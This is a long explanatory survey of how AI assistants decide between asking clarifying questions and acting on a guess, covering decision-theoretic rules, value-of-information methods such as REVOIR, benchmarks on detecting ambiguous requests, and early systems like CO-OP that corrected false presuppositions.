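In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two sides of the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and added probabilities and costs. His twelve principles include asking about key uncertainties while considering that a question may bother the user needlessly, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, and doing less but doing it correctly when in doubt.

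He illustrated them with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut used the words in the message to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 earlier messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

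To decide whether a program should act or do nothing, Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't. Letting the program ask first adds two more outcomes, since the user may or may not have wanted the action. He published no values, but made-up values show how the method works.

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
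|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the calendar. On average, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5p, asking is worth 0.9 and opening the calendar is worth p. So the LookOut program should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and open the calendar if p is above 0.9.

The thresholds depend on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the unwanted calendar's value from 0 to 0.5, LookOut should open the calendar once p passes 0.8. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is worse and the threshold rises.

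LookOut also limited the damage from its mistakes. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time based on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then displayed an apology and disappeared.

### A rule for asking or acting

LookOut had the option of doing nothing because nobody had asked it for anything. Once a user has made a request, the assistant usually has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking, which simplifies the calculation.

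Suppose the assistant's guess is right with probability p. A right result is worth R to the user, and a wrong one leaves them worse off by L. Asking a question takes time and trouble that leave them worse off by c, but their answer makes clear what they want.

- Acting is worth R on average, minus the loss times the chance of suffering it: R − (1 − p)L.
- Asking is worth R − c.

So the assistant should ask when (1 − p)L is greater than c. R drops out because the user gets the right result whether the assistant asks or acts, unless it guesses wrong.

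In the table below, a right result is worth 10 and asking a question subtracts 1, so asking is always worth 9. The last column gives the confidence above which the assistant should act without asking.

| Situation | Chance the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Value of acting | Better choice | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong result is worth −5 | 80% | 15 | 7 | Ask | 93% |
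| The user can correct an error for 2 | 80% | 2 | 9.6 | Act | 50% |
| A wrong result is worth −100 | 80% | 110 | −12 | Ask | 99.1% |
| As in the first row, but the guess is safer | 98% | 15 | 9.7 | Act | 93% |

The first three rows have the same amount of doubt but different right answers, which is the main argument against telling an assistant to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. At 80% confidence, it should list the colleges in Rochester, New York, without asking, but it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

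The second row fits OpenAI's rule on Rochester, since a user who meant Minnesota will see the mistake in the first line and can fix it with a one-word reply. If two Giants teams were equally likely, acting and asking would both be worth 9, which gives some support to OpenAI's decision to treat that request differently.

The second row depends on the user noticing the error. If the user misses half of the wrong guesses and ends up with a result worth −5 each time, acting is worth only 8.3 and the assistant should ask. With these numbers, acting is the better choice only if the user catches more than about 77% of the mistakes. Stating an assumption raises the share of mistakes the user catches, which gives one way to measure its value.

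The rule also assumes that one question removes all doubt, but the user may misread the question or not know the answer. If a question in the first row raises the assistant's confidence only from 80% to 90%, asking is worth 7.5, which is only slightly better than acting.

### The value of information

Decision theorists such as Ronald Howard worked out the general form of this calculation in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The assistant lists what the user might want, with a probability for each, and finds the action with the best average result. Then, for each question it could ask, it finds the best action after each answer the user might give and averages those results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is the amount by which this second average exceeds the first. The assistant asks the question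 whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts if no question is worth its cost.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with a guessing game. The model had to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat with a doctor, for a reward of 10. Each question reduced the reward by 0.05 in both versions. In the medical version, the model kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives, which included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until confident, were tuned separately for each condition.

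### When learning more doesn't help

Many systems choose the question that most reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the user, a reduction researchers call information gain. This method often produces useful questions, but an assistant can become much more certain without making a better decision.

Suppose no vegetarian is coming and the cook is equally likely to be making spaghetti, fettuccine or chicken. Asking which it is would remove all of the expert's uncertainty, so the information gain is as large as it can be. But the value of the information is zero, because the expert would recommend red wine for any of the three.

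*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that, in general, an answer has no positive value unless it changes what the assistant believes, what the user has authorised, or how good a later action would be. Authorisation matters for agents. An assistant may be nearly certain that the user would accept a $4,000 budget for the trip to London, so it would learn little from a "yes", but it would gain permission to spend the money.

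Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured how well current models tell useful questions from useless ones. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses, and withheld some facts that only a simulated operator knew. A solver, a program that finds the best plan exactly, computed how much a planner could lose by not knowing each fact. They paired many of the useful facts with "twins" that sounded just as important but left the best plan unchanged.

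In one task, two vans take people to appointments. The records don't show that the first van must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. A planner who knows only the records and plans cautiously could still end up 35% short of the best plan. The second van must be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not the planner knows this.

A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, so the planner should ask about it.

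The three models that regularly asked questions learned between 39% and 52% of the useful facts before submitting a first plan, and between 32% and 41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task in the main group of large tasks and learned only 37% of the useful facts. The operator answered only questions about specific things, so a model couldn't ask whether there was anything else it should know, as it could with a real dispatcher. That makes the tasks harder than some real ones, but doesn't explain why the models learned the twins almost as often as the useful facts.

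Information gain can still be a good stand-in for a question's value when nearly everything about the user's goal affects the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions whose answers made the user's true goal look more probable. This training raised the success rate of customer-service agents by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. When a shop's agent learns more about a customer's goal, it usually learns a detail it needs for the task, such as which item to exchange or which address to use.

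### Assistance games

The rule for asking or acting weighs the loss from a wrong guess against the burden of a question, and the user bears both. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model in 2016, called an assistance game, that builds this in. A person and an assistant share one reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. The assistant has no aims of its own, so it does best by working out what the person wants and helping them get it.

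Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt this to conversation. The person opens with a request, and the assistant replies with a question or an action. The person's effort in reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions counts against both players. The person's messages, including corrections, are evidence about what they want, so an assistant that acts and is told "no, the other one" learns as much as if it had asked.

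Earlier work on clarifying questions mostly assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version of the problem, the person may be able to correct the answer and let the assistant try again, which makes acting first more attractive.

### How REVOIR decides

Solving such a game exactly would take far too much computation, because people can want and say almost anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program, REVOIR, approximates the solution with a language model. One of their test questions asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947, and Richard Attenborough did in a 1994 remake. The steps below use invented weights and costs.

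1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose only two readings matter, with 0.7 on the 1947 film and 0.3 on the remake.
2. The model writes an answer to give now, and REVOIR scores it against each reading. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 for the 1947 film and 0 for the remake, so answering now is worth 0.7.
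3. The model also writes five possible questions, such as "Which version?" For each one, it plays a user with each of the readings in turn and replies as that user would.
4. After each imagined reply, REVOIR updates the weights, writes the answer it would then give, and scores it. Here the answer would be right for either film. If the exchange costs 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so REVOIR asks.
5. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the value of a second try to the value of answering now. It takes the chance of a correction to be 1 minus the largest weight, here 0.3. The second try would be worth 1, less 0.1 for the trouble of correcting. Answering now is therefore worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and REVOIR answers.

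Every user loses 0.1 here by being asked a question, while only the three in ten who meant the remake lose anything by having to make a correction, which is why the last step reverses the decision.

### Two tests of REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew which meaning was intended, and it also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Short messages carried no penalty, but the penalty rose once a message passed a word limit.

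The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at each method's best-scoring setting. The "reason, then ask or answer" method is ReAct, a common way to build agents where the model writes out its reasoning before each step.

| Method | Score, first answer final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
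| Reason, then ask or answer | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Majority vote of several such attempts | 0.564 | 5.6 | 0.568 | 6.5 |
| Model trained to ask | 0.451 | 3.3 | 0.507 | 4.3 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| REVOIR, using information gain instead | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| REVOIR | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |

These differences in score are small. A model that was shown the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619, so REVOIR's questions closed a little under half of the gap between answering at once and that score. Majority voting scored higher when the first answer was final, but it used more than three times as much text. REVOIR's advantage is mainly that it takes less effort. When the user could make corrections, it came within 0.01 of the best score with about half as many interruptions, and it was the only method that interrupted the user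 less once corrections were possible.

When a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered after some reasoning without asking anything, it outscored every method that asks questions. Its answers tended to cover several readings, and for the Santa question it listed four productions and their actors. The scoring didn't penalise length, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer the list. But REVOIR compares only a question with an answer, and a reply that covers several readings may sometimes be better than both.

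The second test put the assistant in a simulated kitchen, where it did tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of those preferences it satisfied. REVOIR, running on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, was given examples of people's preferences. It scored 59% for people in those examples and 56% for new people. A model that other researchers had trained for this task scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

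REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six points, although some of that gain came from the examples. Without them, it satisfied 50 to 52% of preferences, about the same as always asking, but asked one-eleventh as many questions. This is probably the stronger result of the two tests, because REVOIR had a lot to find out about the preferences and most possible questions were not worth asking.

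No real users took part in either test. Nine people read some of the finished conversations about factual questions and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but the simulated user had accepted seven of the 15 answers they rejected. If real users are harder to satisfy than the simulated one, acting first would lead to more corrections than the test suggests.

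### Where the numbers come from

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, which in these systems come from the language model. Suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to a guess that is right 80% of the time. With the first loss in the worked example, it calculates an expected value of 9.7 and acts, but it gets 7 on average, when asking would have given it 9. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities matched the results reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes mattered ten times as much.

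REVOIR relies on the model even more, because the same model proposes the readings, plays the user, writes the answers and scores them. If the user wants something outside the model's list of five readings, none of the imagined users will want it either, and a question that would have revealed it can look worthless.

Rough probabilities are sometimes enough. When a wrong result is worth −100, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.1% sure, so it should ask at either 80% or 95%. The estimate matters most when the stakes are moderate, as they are in most everyday requests.

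People also have to choose the costs. Raising the cost of a question from 1 to 4 in the worked example lowers the value of asking to 6, below the 7 from acting, so whoever sets the cost largely decides what the assistant does. Horvitz gave LookOut default values and let users change them or set the two thresholds directly. In the kitchen test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the cost at 0.0005 per question because the methods they were comparing ignored cost. Dong and colleagues used the same cost for every question, although a fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. They called the uniform cost a first approximation and left better models of users' effort to later research.

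The method also did worse when questions cost more. In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 when a question cost 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When a question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. The method should have stopped asking questions at that cost, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

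Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that becomes useful only after another is answered. In Tang and colleagues' van task, an unwritten rule limits each ride to 25 minutes. The best plan based on the records alone already obeys this rule, so learning it at the start would change nothing. Once the planner knows the other hidden facts, the best plan changes, and not knowing about the limit could make its plan 14% worse. An assistant that values one question at a time would give the question about the ride limit a value of zero at the start, and might submit its plan before the question became worth asking.

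The computation required grows quickly as a method looks further ahead. With five possible questions and five imagined users, REVOIR simulates 25 exchanges before each decision, and looking two questions ahead in the same way would take 625.

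## Whether assistants notice that a request is unclear

A program such as REVOIR won't ask a question if it finds only one possible meaning for a request. An assistant that states its guess or covers several readings also has to recognise that it is guessing. Of the five views, only the literal one doesn't require the assistant to notice that a request is unclear.

Noticing that a request is unclear, choosing to ask about it, and asking the right question are separate abilities, and an assistant can have one without the others. Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. An assistant may fail to recognise that there is more than one film. It may recognise this and name one actress anyway. Or it may ask a question that doesn't establish which film the user means, such as whether they want the actress's full name.

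### Recognising an unclear question and answering it anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognition and behaviour on the same questions. They drew 1,000 at random from AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of factual questions whose annotators had marked each one as clear or unclear. The sample had 425 clear questions and 575 unclear ones, which the annotators had also rewritten as 2,460 specific questions. Su and Cardie sorted the causes of unclearness into six types:

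- time ("Who was the president?")
- a name that several people share ("Who is Ben Stone?")
- versions of one work ("Who played Annie?")
- scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could mean a continent, a front or a battle)
- wording, such as a phrase with both a literal and a cultural translation
- place ("When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?")

In the recognition test, ten models received a definition of an ambiguous question and judged whether each question fitted it. In the behaviour test, the models answered the questions, and GPT-5 nano labelled whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

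| Model | Called unclear questions unclear | Called clear questions unclear | Asked about unclear questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
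| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, the models classified 62% of the unclear questions as unclear but asked about only 1.2% of them. Su and Cardie concluded that models often recognise that a question is unclear but don't act on it.

The gap is real, but the 62% overstates how often the models recognised an unclear question, because they also called 49% of the clear questions unclear. A model that called every question unclear would score 100% on the unclear ones even if it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Qwen2.5-14B gave nearly the same verdicts on both kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more for the clear questions than for the unclear ones.

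The measure of behaviour is also limited, because the models had been told to answer and a reply naming all three actresses would count as a plain answer, even though many users would be happy with it. All ten models were more than a year old when the study appeared.

Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, as an assistant with a search tool would have. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on unclear ones. The models also told the two kinds apart a little better, labeling 59% of the unclear questions and 38% of the clear ones as unclear. Yet they asked for clarification on only 0.4% of the unclear questions, a third of the earlier rate.

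Su and Cardie's explanation is that a passage works as a cue that the question has an answer. If a search for "Who played Annie?" returns a page about the 1982 film, the model can name an actress and cite a source. The page doesn't show which film the user meant, but the model no longer has the trouble finding an answer that might have prompted it to ask.

People also act on guesses without asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares human and model behaviour in conversations where one person tells another what to build. It reports that human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder who heard "the same thing" went ahead without asking and then found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. The language model asked directly about a similar phrase, "the previous one".

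### Search agents that keep searching

An agent that searches the web has more chances to notice that a request is unclear, because the search results may show that several things fit the description. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use these chances. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer.

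Tao and colleagues started with clear questions and made some of the steps unclear. One question described a game by Pathea Games that had won the bronze prize at a particular indie game awards, then asked about the publisher of the game before it, and continued from there. They changed the description to "won an award", which fits two Pathea games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If an agent picks the wrong game, it still finds a publisher and carries on, so nothing later in the search reveals the mistake. If it asks, a simulated user gives it a clue, such as the name of the award.

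They introduced 463 such problems. Some involved several matching people or products, and others involved different versions, different ranking criteria or a false detail.

| Model | Correct with unclear steps | Correct on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 74.4% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 42.9% |

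The agents could have asked about every unclear step, so most of the lost accuracy came from not asking. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 39.8% of the questions with unclear steps. It asked about fewer than a third of the 146 unclear steps that Tao and colleagues used to compare nine models.

On those steps, agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% for agents that guessed after more than three. Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched more before guessing, though some by only a point or two. Extra searching didn't make up for the missing detail, since no web page contained information about which game the user meant. The agents may have searched more on harder steps, so these results don't show that searching caused the failures.

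The 93.4% is a slight overestimate of how well asking works, because Tao and colleagues wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity, and a real user might not remember which prize the game had won.

When the agents did ask, between 79% and 95% of their questions were on target, depending on the model. Their main weakness was recognising the problem or choosing to ask. A prompt that warned them about possible ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, still far below their results on clear questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

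The research agents that Wen and colleagues studied mostly gave no sign of noticing that their questions were incomplete. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing.

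### Finding the gap that matters

The wording of an ambiguous request shows that the request can be read in more than one way. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an underspecified request gives no such sign, so a model can silently fill in the missing value.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, tested whether assistants notice unclear requests, using 419 programming tasks. They deleted one to three necessary details from each task and wrote the question that would recover each one. The model could ask up to six questions, one at a time, before writing its program.

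Each model's questions received a score from 0 to 1. A question that recovered a deleted detail earned 1 point in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third, and the score was the total divided by the highest possible total. No model scored above 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2 questions per task, more than the roughly 1.6 needed, but many of them were not about the missing details. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

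The models were better at spotting some gaps than others. Three always asked about missing rules for rounding, but when the missing rule was for comparing or ranking items, no model asked more than 12.5% of the time. Su and Cardie found a similar pattern. When their models correctly called a question unclear, the models tended to attribute this to a name shared by more than one thing, while people more often pointed to scope.

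Missing prohibitions may be the hardest to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or rule. The agents used models including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with its context and tools. Unclear goals cut the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules cut it by only 2 points, but they cut the share of runs that obeyed the rules by 73 points.

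An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent that hasn't been told about a prohibition can finish the job without asking. The researchers estimated that if the agents' questions had been answered, they would have completed more tasks, but most of the rule-breaking would have remained. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model that seldom asks in one product may ask more in another.

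*LHAW* (2026) describes a way to find out which missing details warrant a question, by removing a detail from a task and running agents on it repeatedly. If the agents consistently fail, the detail is critical. If their results vary, it may matter, and if the results stay the same, the omission is harmless. This works for building a test, but an assistant talking to a user can't run the task many times before deciding whether to ask.

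### Four ways to detect an unclear request

Early benchmarks mostly had models sort single questions into clear and unclear. Researchers now study whether an assistant asks for clarification during a task, but a product that asks selectively still needs a way to detect unclear requests. Each of the four main methods can flag a request as unclear when the model is unsure of the facts, not of what the user wants.

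The simplest way to detect an unclear request is to ask the model directly, but in Su and Cardie's results, GPT-4o called 62% of the clear questions unclear. This fell to 36% when it had the retrieved passages. The passages contained facts about the subject but nothing about the user, so without them GPT-4o may have called some questions unclear because it didn't know the answer. The passages may also have shown that only one reading was plausible.

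**Sampling several answers** means asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. If a model has information on both films, its answers may alternate between the two actors, which is a useful sign that the question is unclear. But answers can also vary because the model is guessing at the answer to a clear question. If the model has information only on the 2016 film, it will answer "Johansson" every time, and the question will look clear.

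**Comparing interpretations** is meant to separate these cases. The model writes several clarified versions of the question, one for each film, and answers each one. The program measures how spread out the answers are overall, then subtracts the average spread within each clarified version. The remainder is the disagreement that the unclear question caused.

The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 when all answers agree. If a model gives a consistent answer for each film and treats the two films as equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit before clarification and 0 after, so the question scores 1. If the question has only one reading and the model's answers are split evenly between two actors, the entropy is 1 bit both before and after, so the question scores 0.

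Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model's ignorance can still distort the score. A model that answers "Johansson" for both films gets a score of 0 even though the question is ambiguous. A model can also get a score above 0 when there is no ambiguity, because it answers two rewordings of the same question differently. Their program therefore leaves out the answers. It lists clarified questions, merges those with the same meaning and measures the spread of the interpretations.

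Across three benchmarks, this method ranked an unclear request above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers and 50% for random guessing. The gain is small, but the method used between 4 and 26 times less output text. It still depends on factual knowledge, because a model that lacks information about the 2016 film won't list it.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues accept this dependence and measure only the readings a given model knows. Their program collects possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to that question. This suits an assistant choosing between the answers it has. But if the user meant a film the model doesn't know, the method won't help, and the user will get a confident answer about a different film.

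Researchers can test whether a model detects an unclear question without relying on its words, by reading its **internal activations**, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of three small open models, recorded before the models had written anything. The classifier distinguished unclear questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and sometimes most of the signal came from a single neuron. When the researchers changed the activations of a few such neurons, models that had answered directly became more likely to hold back from answering.

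This is far better than the other methods, but the classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. The unclear questions lacked details such as a time or place, so it may have learned to spot missing dates, even though a question can be clear without a date. A strong signal also doesn't show what kind of problem caused it. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found an equally simple signal for impossible tasks, such as computing the cotangent of −540 degrees, where the user's meaning is clear.

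Du and Hu's result helps explain why models recognise a problem and answer anyway. The signal for impossible tasks was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, so the model had the information but had not been trained to act on it. Developers may be able to add that step separately. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a small program that decides whether an unchanged language model should ask or answer. It chose the right number of questions more often than two standard training methods did.

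### More reasoning, more or fewer questions

The evidence is mixed on whether models notice more gaps when they reason before replying. When Tao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro from medium to high, the share of unclear steps it detected rose from 37% to 47%. In Fang and colleagues' programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning turned on, 0.24 per task compared with 0.29 without it, and its questions were no better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low".

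The difference may come from what the model has to reason about. A search agent can think over results that show two matching games, while a model with only the text of a programming task may use the extra reasoning to write a better program based on its first interpretation. This is only a guess, because so few models were tested each way.

### Counting needless questions

A test with only unclear requests can't show whether an assistant notices that a request is unclear, because an assistant that always asks would also do well. Every task in Fang and colleagues' ClarifyCodeBench is missing a detail. The benchmark lowers a model's score for asking too many questions, but it can't measure how often the model would interrupt someone whose request was complete.

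DiscoBench mixes clear and unclear steps and counts a question at a clear step as an error. Its main detection score, F1, combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of unclear steps it asked about. This score penalizes unnecessary questions only mildly. If half the steps are unclear, an agent that asked a well-aimed question at every step would score 67%, higher than any of the 11 models scored when not warned about ambiguity.

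A better test would include a clear and an unclear version of each request, accept a stated assumption or an answer that covers both readings in place of a question, and penalize each kind of error. Scores would depend on the size of the penalties and the share of requests that are unclear. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are unclear and the penalty for a needless question is 1 point. An assistant that always asks would lose 900 points, while one that never asks would lose 500 if the penalty for each missed question is 5 points and 2,000 if it is 20.

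More than half the questions in Su and Cardie's sample are unclear, which makes asking for clarification look more useful than it would be if only a tenth were. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of unclear questions in everyday use.

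## Requests that rest on a false belief

A request can be clear and still have no good direct answer, because the person asking has a fact wrong. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) imagines an administrator who asks a university database which students got an F in a course called CIS500 in spring 1977. The program returns an empty list. The administrator then asks whether anyone failed the course, how many people passed it, and whether it was given that term, and the program answers no, zero, and no. It could have reported that the course wasn't given in response to the first question.

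The administrator needed to hear that nobody taught the course that term. Asking what they meant or guessing why they wanted the list would not have helped. They already knew which course and term they had in mind, and the question "Do you mean spring 1977?" would only have strengthened their belief that the course ran.

### How CO-OP found the mistake

Kaplan called these short, accurate, useless replies "stonewalling" and built a program, CO-OP, that avoided them. CO-OP used only the database, a dictionary that linked words to database records, and the wording of the question. It had no model of its user and no general knowledge. It handled the question "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" in these steps.

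1. It turned the question into a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. The links were the relations in the question, so that students got Fs, Fs were in courses, and courses were in linguistics.
2. It ran the whole chain as a query. If it found any students, it listed them and stopped.
3. If it found none, it ran each connected piece of the chain as a query of its own. There are nine, including "students", "linguistics courses" and "Fs in linguistics courses".
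4. It looked for the smallest piece that came back empty and reported that one. If the database held no linguistics courses, it replied, "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

If every part of the query returns results and only the full query returns nothing, CO-OP can't detect any mistake by the user, and "none" is a fair answer.

The program doesn't need a model of the user because it can infer what the user believes from the question. Kaplan argued that a person who asks a question must think more than one answer is possible. Someone who knew there were no linguistics courses would already know that nobody had failed one, and would have no reason to ask. The method also worked on a new database without changes to its reasoning, and it did no extra work when the first query succeeded.

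Kaplan tried CO-OP on a real database of computer users and research sponsors at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. A hypothetical department head, looking for research money, asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage. Later the department head asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. NASA Headquarters sponsors nothing in that field, but each part of the question matches something in the database, so CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any such projects and offers a list of everything NASA Headquarters does sponsor.

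CO-OP has a weakness: it checks for a false belief only when the answer is empty. When the department head asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, there was one for each project, and CO-OP listed them all without comment, which did no harm. But an administrator who wrongly thinks CIS500 is compulsory could learn from CO-OP that twelve students failed it and would get no hint of the error.

### A test for presuppositions

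A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and the usual test is whether it is still taken for granted when the sentence is negated. "John knows that the Beatles broke up" and "John doesn't know that the Beatles broke up" both take the break-up for granted, as do the questions "Does John know...?" and "Doesn't John know...?" With a question that begins with "what" or "which", it is easier to negate an answer. If someone asks what day John goes to his weekly piano lesson, the answers "He goes on Tuesday" and "He doesn't go on Tuesday" both take for granted that he has a weekly lesson.

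The failed course doesn't quite pass this test. "Some students failed CIS500" implies that someone taught it, but "no students failed CIS500" is true even if nobody did. Kaplan used the word "presumption" for a belief that every answer except one implies, as in "Did Sandy pass the prelims?", where "yes" implies that Sandy took them and "no" doesn't. Both kinds of false belief call for a correction, and researchers who test language models seldom separate them. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects real patients' questions in which a physician's reply steers away from a mistaken assumption, and it counts as an assumption anything the patient "assumes to be true" in asking.

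### Why the user believes it

CO-OP could report that something didn't exist, but it couldn't address the reason the user thought it did. In *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions* (1988), McCoy studied transcripts of people correcting one another and found that a full correction denies the mistake, gives the right fact, and then addresses whatever probably caused the mistake. If someone says whales are fish, an expert might reply that they are mammals, concede that they have fins and live in water, and add that they breathe through lungs and feed their young with milk.

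The third part depends on the conversation. In McCoy's main example, a user who is thinking of buying Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, asks what the penalty is for taking the money out early, though there is none. If the user has said they want something short-term in small amounts, the best reply is "T-Bills don't have a penalty. Were you thinking of Money Market Certificates?" If they have said they want something safe from the government, Treasury bonds are the better guess.

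McCoy's program, ROMPER, found the likely confusion by looking for something that resembled a Treasury bill but did have a penalty. It scored similarity by adding the weights of the features two things shared and subtracting the weights of those on which they differed. Each weight reflected how much the feature mattered to the conversation. A difference counted twice, once for each thing. The table uses McCoy's weights and descriptions, and counts any feature without a weight as zero.

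| Topic of the conversation and weights | Treasury bill and money market certificate | Treasury bill and Treasury bond |
|---|---|---|
| Saving: maturity 1, denomination 1, safety 0.5 | Same maturity and denomination, different safety: 2 − 1 = 1 | Same safety, different maturity and denomination: 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 |
| Who issues it: issuer 1, safety 1, place of purchase 0.5 | All three differ: 0 − 5 = −5 | All three the same: 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 |

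If ROMPER found nothing similar, it gave only the denial and the right fact.

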